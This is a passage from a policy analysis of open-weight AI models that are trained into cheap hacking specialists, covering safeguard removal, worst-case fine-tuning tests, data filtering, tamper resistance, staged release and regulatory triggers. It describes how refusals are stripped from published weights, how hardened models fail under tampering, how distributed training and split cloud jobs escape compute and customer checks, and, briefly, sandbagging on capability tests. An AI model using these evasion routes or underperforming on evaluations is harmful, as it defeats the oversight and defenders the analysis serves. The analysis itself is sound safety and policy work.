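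A teacher model weaker than the frontier can be adequate, because the builder keeps only its successes. By Normann and colleagues' estimate, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about half a cent per attempt on their test, so 2,000 successful records would cost less than $10 if every attempt succeeded. A teacher that succeeded once in ten attempts would need about 20,000 attempts, which would cost around $93, or somewhat more if its failures ran longer. This works only if the teacher's successes cover the whole skill. If it solved the easy machines but never the hard ones, the small model would have no examples of the hard ones.

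For a skill that a program can check, limits on access to frontier models may stop slowing the spread before any open-weight model matches the best closed ones. In cybersecurity, open-weight models usually take 4 to 7 months to match a closed model's score, but one with a much lower score could already provide enough examples to train a small model. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in only one of ten attempts, but someone who ran it often enough could collect a set of complete attacks. It is unclear whether a small model could learn such a long task from them.

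Publishing a trained specialist model weakens access controls further. The Vienna group released its model, so anyone who wants this skill can now get it without a teacher model.

### Where access controls can still work

Access controls can still be useful for skills that open-weight models lack. In the July 2026 tests, for instance, only closed models achieved the most severe kind of browser exploit. Anyone who wanted examples at the time had to get them from a closed model, whose safeguards made that harder.

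Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, although developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. A chokepoint is useful if a few suppliers control something that builders need and can't easily get elsewhere. By that standard, the strongest candidates lie earlier in the process than the training of a small specialist:

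- **The weights of closed frontier models.** Anyone who obtained them could remove the safeguards and use the model as a teacher without being watched. The legal case for control is also stronger here than for hosted access, because Harvard Law Review considers that access to weights probably does count as a release of technology. Yet the November rule formally removed the export classification for model weights, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.
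- **Answers about skills that no public model has.** A hosting company can block these answers or limit them to vetted users. It gains little by doing the same for skills that open-weight models already have, and it inconveniences defenders.
- **Large supplies of advanced chips and the machines that make them.** Few companies produce either, and developers need many chips to train a new large model. Restrictions can therefore delay the next public teacher, even though they can't prevent anyone from learning from the current ones.

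An August article in Just Security accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays, but argues that export controls can't determine who leads in AI when developers worldwide share and adapt open-weight models. This argument is mainly about national advantage. Even if a delay of a few months didn't change China's long-term position, it could give a hospital time to repair its systems.

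The United States also can't control whether a foreign developer publishes its weights. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, make the open-weight models that have led in hacking. American controls can make their training slower and more expensive, but once they have a capable model, they and their government decide whether to release it.

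## What developers can do before releasing weights

A developer has to take most precautions before publishing a model's weights, because it can't correct the copies afterwards. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. That model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

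### Which safeguards survive release

AISI points out that monitoring, bans and classifiers all depend on controlling access. A developer therefore gives them up permanently when it publishes the weights. It can publish a classifier alongside the model, but users can switch the classifier off.

A model learns to refuse requests during training, so its refusals remain in the published copy. But people who have the weights can usually remove the refusals with little effort. Tse and colleagues note that once a skilled team has published a version without refusals, anyone can download and run it.

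For hacking, refusals may offer little protection to begin with. OpenAI's gpt-oss never refused in the company's own hacking tests. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits when the British and American institutes tested it.

A high refusal rate is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe to publish. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a large open-weight model, refused 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure describes Beam as released, and a version that someone else has retrained could behave quite differently.

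### Testing the worst case

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

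They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both fields. This indicates whether the retrained model is dangerous in absolute terms. They also compared the biology version with open-weight models, which indicates whether publishing it would add much to what people can already download.

In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of four in-house tests and below it on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the in-house tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

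Training for hacking achieved much less. The researchers used 264 challenges from security contests and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on those rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger one and two ways of choosing among several answers, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

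According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field, even after this training. OpenAI released gpt-oss and kept the retrained versions private.

OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. That error is on the side of caution, but Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on such comparisons. If each new open-weight model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

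Few developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for the most popular model from each of the ten organisations whose 2025 language models had the most downloads. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately modified version. Some of the others may have done so without reporting it.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, tested each release candidate with and without its refusals, in five languages. A commercial security company assessed the model's hacking skill, and two Swiss government bodies assessed its overall risk and its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testing without refusals can show what a model is already capable of, but not what further training could add, because removing refusals adds no new skill.

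In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open-weight release. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so at least one leading open-weight developer has endorsed such testing in principle.

### How long a worst-case result stays valid

A worst-case test measures what the developer could do with the training material it had at the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and included no undiscovered flaws in real software. A year later, the Feyospace team used a large collection of recorded attempts to raise a 35-billion-parameter model's CyberGym score about fivefold. The models and tests differ, so gpt-oss might not have improved as much. But OpenAI's small gain in 2025 wasn't a general limit on how much training can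 improve a model.

OpenAI's test was also broad, because professional contests require many different skills. The researchers blamed most failures on general weaknesses such as giving up too early and managing time badly. The Vienna group instead trained a model for one narrow task. A developer could run a test like OpenAI's, find little improvement, and release a model that somebody else can turn into a very good specialist for about $120.

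A more informative test would train the model separately on each of several narrow tasks that a program can generate and check. This would cost little compared with building the model. Small models are also worth testing separately. OpenAI concentrated on the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss because it was more capable, but the 20-billion-parameter version is the one that fits on a consumer graphics card.

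More training can also improve a model that has already had a lot of it. Reflection AI trained Beam by reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks and saw no sign that its improvement was levelling off. Few outsiders could continue training at that scale, but the published version evidently still had room to improve.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after a material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. The developer makes most of these changes itself. But a released model also becomes more dangerous if someone else publishes a better set of practice machines, even though its weights stay the same. The developer could repeat its test with the new machines. The result would come too late to stop the release, but the developer could use it to warn defenders and inform its decision on the next model.

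Developers can also leave a margin for future improvements. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a capability threshold at a lower skill level than a closed one. The right margin is hard to choose because it depends on what other people will build over the model's lifetime.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than teaching it to withhold that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For others, a program removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents. In a more selective version,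 a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training text and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using 305 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 training steps, but they still knew far less about it than the unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

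The 10,000 steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $80 at the hourly rate the Vienna group paid. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily afford more retraining. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, because the public benchmark they used, with its accompanying texts, had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

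Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract. An added safeguard prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text.

Results from other models vary. OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved the amount it took from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no clear effect.

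Removing individual words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After word and phrase filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models, although the trend may not continue.

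Developers can also confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer can then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this approach to work only at small scale.

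*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that developers can also filter training data to suppress historical events or political views. If they filter public datasets, they can affect other people's models too. This is a reason to publish a filter's rules, even if the removed text stays private.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists information about cyberattacks and biological attacks among the things developers can limit by choosing pretraining data carefully. The evidence so far comes from biology and medicine, and there are several reasons to expect this to work less well for hacking.

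Filtering seems to work best on broad, distinct fields of knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer can remove much of the literature on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general assistant. But hacking draws on programming, networks and operating systems, which many customers want a model to understand. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses coding to illustrate this trade-off between safety and usefulness. Filtering out Docker's documentation might keep the Vienna specialist weak at Docker, but it would make the model worse for the many programmers who use it.

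A model that lacks knowledge of a software flaw can also get it easily, as the experimental worm did by reading published security notices. In biology, a user can give the model a paper, but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

The cost of training material differs even more. O'Brien and colleagues hope good data will be scarce, but in hacking, a program can generate the practice machines, and a public teacher model can solve them for a few dollars.

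A narrower filter might still help by removing working exploits and published solutions to security contests while keeping ordinary technical documentation. The model might then succeed too rarely to learn from practice, but imitating a teacher could make up for this. None of these studies tested such a filter against a Vienna-style training run. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem.

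### Making a model resist retraining

Developers can use tamper-resistant training to make a finished model harder to modify for harmful purposes. In some versions, they simulate an attacker's retraining and adjust the weights so that the retraining has less effect. In others, they try to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects so that an attacker has less to recover. Enough further training can undo any known safeguard, so the goal is to increase the work an attacker must do.

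Developers of these methods often report that the methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best ones last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The Vienna group's whole practice stage took 300 steps, though the size of a step varies between studies.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) is the most systematic comparison of how well open-weight models resist tampering. It tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general test fell by no more than 10%. On a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind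 of tampering.

These tests measured whether a model would refuse harmful requests. Someone training a hacking specialist wants instead to add skill to a model that may never have refused. A defence would have to stop the model from getting better at breaking into a Linux machine while allowing it to learn to manage one. Much of the training text for the two skills would look the same. Tamper resistance might slow a careless attacker, but a developer can't rely on it when deciding whether a model is safe to publish.

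### Releasing weights in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can offer limited access first. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 and, according to Tse and colleagues, published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During limited access, testers can find dangerous skills while the developer can still change or withhold the model, and defenders can start repairing the flaws the model finds.

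The testing period before release has to be long enough for the results to matter. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it during those 11 days. That is enough time for automated tests, but hardly enough for outsiders to retrain the model several times and investigate what it can do. Outsiders also can't freely change the weights of a hosted model, so they need private access to the weights to measure the worst case.

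Tse and colleagues divide releases into three zones. Models whose risk stays acceptable even after hostile modification can be released openly. They recommend staged or restricted access for intermediate cases, and suspending the release of models that cross a "red line". Most of this depends on the developer's judgement of its own product. A company that earns money or prestige from open releases has a reason to put its model in a lower-risk zone, which makes outside testing more valuable.

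Other technical compromises are less ready for use. A developer could publish most of a model and keep some layers on its own servers, or encrypt the model so that it runs only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues report that splitting a model causes delays and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The encryption methods they describe can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than even the Vienna specialist.

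### Releasing environments, datasets and specialist models

Most of these precautions concern companies that publish general models. People who train those models for a specialized task also decide what to publish, and researchers have made very different choices.

| Work | Published | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| The Vienna hacking specialist | Code, data and trained models | – |
| Wallace and colleagues | A general account of the training | The versions of gpt-oss trained for biology and hacking |
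| O'Brien and colleagues | Code and filtered models | Dangerous text removed by the filter |
| Hossain and colleagues | The full toolkit for tampering tests | – |

*DACE* (2026) uses an attacking model to improve another model's safety. Its developers withheld the attacker's weights but published a collection of attacks without the operational details. Researchers can obtain the full collection if they agree not to misuse it. The paper describes these restrictions in its answers to a standard checklist, under a question about safeguards for risky models and data. According to the checklist, effective safeguards are difficult, and researchers should make a "best faith effort".

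Wallace and colleagues justified publishing their study by saying that a general description would help attackers little and that openness about the tests had real benefits. O'Brien and colleagues argued that they had used only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and that their models were weaker than others already available. The Vienna release has a similar defence, since its generators cover publicly documented weaknesses and the model needs an existing account on the target machine. That defence would not cover a specialist model that could build new browser exploits.

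Researchers should decide what to withhold based on how much work each item would save an attacker. Recorded solutions to the Vienna machines save very little, because a publicly available teacher model can produce more. The specialist's weights save more, since anyone with a suitable graphics card can use them immediately. The generators may be the most useful to a determined builder, who could add new weaknesses and train a better model whenever a better base model came out. Withholding the generators is worthwhile mainly if they were hard to build. CTF-Dojo made its practice systems from a public teaching archive, so others could do the same.

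A security researcher could publish the results, a small test set and an outline of the method, and give the generators and weights only to people with a plausible defensive or scientific use. This would let others check the main findings. It would not be secure, because any recipient could pass the files on, but it would create a record of who had them. Websites that host models could support this. According to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

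### Weighing the benefits of openness

Restrictions have drawbacks for safety as well as for business. Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 models freely because the weights were public, and O'Brien and colleagues published the weights of their own models so that others could study how a model that never learned a subject differs from one that learned it but suppresses it. Such research is difficult or impossible when outsiders can reach a model only through a company's servers.

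Open weights also let defenders keep the details of their systems private, and AISI adds that no provider can change or withdraw a model that defenders depend on. This matters because Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight in June 2026.

These benefits are greatest for general models, which serve too many people for any developer to vet individually. A model specialized for hacking has far fewer legitimate users, mostly security teams and researchers, and its developer could check many of them. Restricting the specialized model therefore loses fewer of these benefits than restricting a general one, and may be worth doing even if it delays attackers only until someone builds another.

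## What else regulation could be keyed to

Developers now choose whether to test a small model before publishing it. A government that wanted to require such precautions would need a trigger, which is a fact that brings a model or a person under a rule. Current laws mostly use training computation, and researchers have argued since 2024 over whether it is a good trigger.

### The dispute over the first filter

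Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for a limited role. Because compute is easy to calculate early but only a crude guide to risk, they would use it to trigger only duties that impose little burden if the model turns out to be harmless, such as notification and testing. Test results would then determine whether more burdensome safeguards are required. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it orders a full risk assessment, and the EU requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users.

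*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also treats thresholds as a simple, imprecise way of pre-selecting models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that when the duty is to register, a false alarm only causes a company to do unnecessary paperwork.

This reasoning is much stronger for false alarms than for missed models. If the filter selects a harmless model, tests will clear it, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler accepted this because they considered models below the threshold "highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale societal harm". They also expected that post-training would not let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger models.

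*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the main case against thresholds. Hooker observes that the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year because data, training methods and designs improve. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Some of the methods responsible, such as giving a model tools or more time to reason, add little or nothing to the computation counted as training. Scaling laws don't solve this problem, because they predict a model's error on text much better than they predict when a particular skill will appear. Hooker concludes that nobody can say how much computation separates risky models from safe ones, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

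Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited role they gave thresholds. Both sides agree that computation is a poor measure of risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for a first filter. That depends on how many dangerous models it would miss.

Later evidence supports each side on different points. Hooker's objection that the thresholds covered almost no existing models was true in 2024, but the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is that 81 models will exceed even 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones also tend to compare a new small model with an older large one, such as Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B. These comparisons show how fast methods improve, but they are weak evidence about models of the same age. In 2025, small models still trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months on general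 tests, so a filter based on computation remains a reasonable way to find the models where broad new abilities appear first.

Heim and Koessler's expectation about post-training has proved less accurate. GLM-5.3 came about two months after GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes its leap in exploit building to post-training alone. Heim and Koessler recommended retesting improved versions periodically, which would now have to happen every few weeks. Leapfrogging has clearly happened on a narrow skill, where the Vienna specialist outscored a general model with almost eight times as many parameters.

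Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a moving one, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep the workload predictable as long as the number of models stayed stable. If modified models counted and people published 100,000 of them in a year, the top 5% would be 5,000 models. The index would catch a small specialized model only if it included a test for that model's dangerous skill and the developer had to report the model.

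A good alternative to computation should therefore reach a small specialist without causing too many false alarms or costing too much to enforce.

### A lower line for one subject

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker reports that one such model soon exceeded it sixfold and that several others came within a factor of ten, without clearly posing more risk than their predecessors. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set. Galactica, a general science model with 120 billion parameters, could work with biological sequences but probably didn't count as a biological model.

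Heim and Koessler give two conditions for a subject-specific threshold. More computation must mean more risk in that subject, and the number of developers able to reach the threshold must be small enough for a regulator to oversee. They doubt that specialised biological tools meet either condition, because data quality matters more for these tools and they use about a hundredth of the computation that general models do.

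Models specialised in hacking meet neither condition. The Vienna model got worse when the researchers trained it for too long, and thousands of people could afford the computation for the final run. A rule for models trained "primarily" on hacking data would also have missed the Vienna model, because specialisation added at most 0.02% to the operations used to train it. Widening the rule to models trained on any hacking data would cover most general models, since ordinary web text includes a great deal about computer security.

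### Lines for post-training and for use

A threshold for post-training alone would be more useful for large models than for small ones. The lowest figure in the proposals discussed here is 10^23 operations, more than 500 times the upper limit for the Vienna runs. But Reflection AI's four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips would have used up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations if each chip matched an H100 and ran at full speed. At a tenth of that speed, the total would still be 25 times the proposed threshold. A post-training threshold could therefore alert a regulator to major improvements that a developer makes without a new pretraining run.

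Regulators could also count inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos as identifying four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation for inference. In Ansari's illustration, a skill that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length.

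*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that such a threshold would depend on both the model and how it is used. The same weights could be exempt for one customer and regulated for another. The host of a closed model could at least measure use. Ansari examined 20 ways of governing models at this stage and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. That finding applies to large commercial providers, however, and a person who runs a model at home has no provider to measure use.

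The specialist also needs very little inference. At two operations per parameter per token, an attack as long as the teacher's recorded ones would take about:

2 × (4 × 10^9) × 8,750 ≈ 7 × 10^13 operations

Someone could make 1.4 million such attempts before using 10^20 operations. A limit low enough to cover a single attack would also cover ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

### Measured capability

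A trigger based on tested skill could cover the specialist whatever its size. Running the specialist through all 120 attempts would cost about 24 cents in computing, based on the Vienna group's estimate of running costs.

Finding the models and choosing the tests is the hard part. A regulator can't test a model it has never heard of, and a broad hacking test may miss a model that excels at one task. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in the instructions can change a result considerably, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks a skill. Developers can also choose favourable tests or make a model deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging.

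How often a capability trigger raises false alarms depends on how many general models have the same skill. A law covering every model that succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on the Vienna test would cover the specialist, but also Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The test would correctly identify their skill, but the law would impose hacking safeguards on general assistants that people use mainly for other things, and would have to cover more of them every year. A capability trigger works better for a skill that is still rare, such as building complete browser exploits.

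Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training computation for improvements in methods by estimating how much computation an older method would have needed to reach the same score. If the score came from a hacking test, a specialist model could have high effective compute despite its tiny training run. But someone would have to run the hacking test first, so effective compute would be no easier to use than the test result. Researchers also disagree about which score to use and when to measure it, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to rely on effective compute for now.

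### The developer's size and spending

A regulator can check a company's revenue and spending from its accounts, and few companies are large enough to need checking. Under current laws, these figures mainly determine how heavy a developer's duties are once it has trained a model above the compute threshold. A legislature could drop the compute condition and require the largest companies to test every open-weight model they release, including small ones.

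Such a law would cover the small models from which specialists are trained. Alibaba, Google and OpenAI have all published small open-weight models that other people can train further. The law could require worst-case tests for narrow hacking skills before release. Some of the tested models would turn out to be harmless, but large companies can afford the unnecessary tests. The requirement would bind only companies within the law's reach, though, and developers abroad also release small models.

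A rule based on a company's size or spending would not bind the person who does the specialised training. A spending threshold low enough to catch a $121 training run would also catch most hobbyists. Company size will also become a less effective filter over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so organisations well below any spending threshold will be able to train better base models.

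Regulation could also be keyed to a model's number of users, another measure of size. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with training computation to cover the most widely used models, because more users mean more opportunities for accidents and misuse. But nobody knows the number before release, and a model specialized in hacking can do serious damage with one user.

### Use and harm

A law can instead prohibit what someone does with a model. Heim and Koessler argue that criminal law and liability for damage should never depend on training computation, and existing computer-crime laws don't. Such laws cause few false alarms, but they work only if investigators can find the attacker.

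Harm is the most accurate measure of risk, but it can be measured only after it occurs. For damage that is large or irreversible, Heim and Koessler also want measures that work in advance.

Regulation could be keyed to the purpose a developer declares. A law could require anyone who publishes a model for offensive security to test it, keep a record of who downloads it, or restrict access. This would have covered the Vienna group, which described its model openly. But most of the people bound by the law would be defenders. It would miss anyone who didn't disclose their purpose, and it might lead honest researchers to publish less.

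### The strictest proposal

All of these triggers leave people free to train small models. The most restrictive design in this debate, a draft treaty led by the United States and China, also limits hardware and research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Barnett does. Their aim is to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities before researchers know how to control it, and they treat hacking by small models as a side issue.

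The full draft and MIRI's *Summary* set these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Holding chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that greatly raises general capabilities or cuts the computation they need | Controlled or prohibited |

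Each limit exists because another would fail without it. A ban on large training runs needs inspectors who can find the chips, so owners have to move their clusters into monitored buildings. Better methods would let developers build dangerous models below the training limit, so the treaty also restricts research into those methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports controlling AI through hardware, had already warned that progress in hardware and software would gradually erode many such controls.

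Barnett designs the treaty around what would make it impossible later. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors can't verify that its developer has deleted every copy, so the treaty has to stop anyone from creating such a model. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on research. Inspectors might enforce these limits by interviewing researchers regularly. This is feasible while few people can advance frontier AI, but it would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

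These rules would be very burdensome. The limits on new training would apply to models far below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were both trained with more than four times the permitted computation. By the usual rule of thumb, a new model trained on as much text as Qwen3 could have at most about 4.6 billion parameters. A well-funded university laboratory has about 16 H100s, so some academic groups would have to move their chips into monitored facilities. Any run above 10^22 operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

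Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also see some added risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than they expect without a treaty. As precedent for the research limits, MIRI cites the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment it is created. States could enforce the treaty with sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities.

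The treaty's proponents accept these burdens because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and they believe the chance is higher without a halt. A government that shared that view could reasonably accept heavy burdens too. The evidence about small models that specialize in hacking would not justify them, and the treaty would barely affect such models. People could keep using existing models. The Vienna group used a quarter of the permitted number of chips and, counting only its final runs, at most about 1/50 of the computation that requires monitoring. The research limits exempt narrow applications and would mainly slow the arrival of better base models.

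### Where cluster limits leak

A developer could try to evade a limit on cluster size by spreading a large training run over many small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange enormous amounts of data continuously. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites share and combine their changes. Because the sites exchange data only periodically and compress it first, an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

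In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), also at MIRI, simulated such runs. Rahman assumed that each site stayed within Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents, connections ran at 100 megabits a second, and training could last up to about two years.

| Training computation | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Equivalent computation after correcting for poor model size |
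|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed treaty limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column matters because each small site has limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient. As a result, a distributed run of 10^26 operations produces a model about as good as one from an efficient run with one-fifth as many operations. At the EU's threshold, distributed training costs about three times as much as using a single cluster.

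These figures are least certain for the largest runs. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and researchers measured many of the simulated losses on models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text and can keep the operation secret for two years. But the scenario in the first row needs only two sites, so the loophole in the proposed treaty doesn't depend on much extrapolation.

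The European and Californian laws apply to a model however its developer arranges the chips, so distributing a training run does not exempt the model. But doing so makes the run easier to hide from a regulator that relies on developers to report themselves.

Rahman recommends limiting each unregistered site's memory as well as its computing speed. Fifty older A100 chips stay below the speed limit but hold more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s. Limiting memory would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 operations by about half. Rewards for whistleblowers would also help, because a distributed operation needs many installers and technicians. Limiting internet speeds would be an extreme burden on everyone else, and monitoring traffic would probably fail because operators can disguise it.

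*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as the permitted amount of computation falls, inspectors' ability to find hidden chips fails before their other controls do. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the same power per chip, the Vienna group's four H100s would draw about 4 kilowatts, 1/2,500 as much. The paper's analysis excludes consumer graphics cards.

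The specialist's maker doesn't need any of the techniques in Rahman's simulation, because four H100s have a quarter of the memory that Rahman would allow at an unregistered site. Rahman chose that limit to exempt ordinary research workstations with four to eight chips.

### Checks on cloud customers

Most people who train a specialist model will rent chips, so cloud companies have a chance to notice. Know-your-customer rules modelled on those for banks would require these companies to verify who their customers are and what they intend to do. In the earlier study of hardware controls, Ansari considers such checks feasible within a few years. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the company adds up these chip-hours and issues a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold.

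The Vienna group would not have come close to triggering a warning. Its final runs took 53 chip-hours. An H100 running at full speed would need about 28 million hours to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so even if the provider issued its first warning at 1% of that threshold, the warning would come after about 280,000 chip-hours.

Earlier proposals for customer checks had the same gap. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that these proposals applied only above a certain amount of computation, because checking every customer would be a massive burden. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required checks only on customers who rented enough computing power to train a model the bill covered.

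A provider could look for suspicious jobs of any size, but it would have little evidence for identifying them. According to Ansari, software that measures power, memory and network use can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, at least when customers aren't trying to hide it. That would show only that the specialist's job is AI training, which thousands of other customers are also running. The chips do much the same arithmetic whether a model is learning to attack Linux machines or to repair them.

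Suppose a provider had software that flagged 95% of the training jobs that produce hacking specialists and only 5% of other jobs. If 10 of 100,000 small training jobs produced specialists, the software would flag 9 or 10 of them along with about 5,000 others. Staff would then have to read customers' code and data to tell them apart, and many of the real specialists would belong to security companies.

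Customers can also split a job between providers or avoid the cloud. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. The training that took 53 hours on an H100 would take roughly one to three weeks on a consumer card, if it fit in the card's memory.

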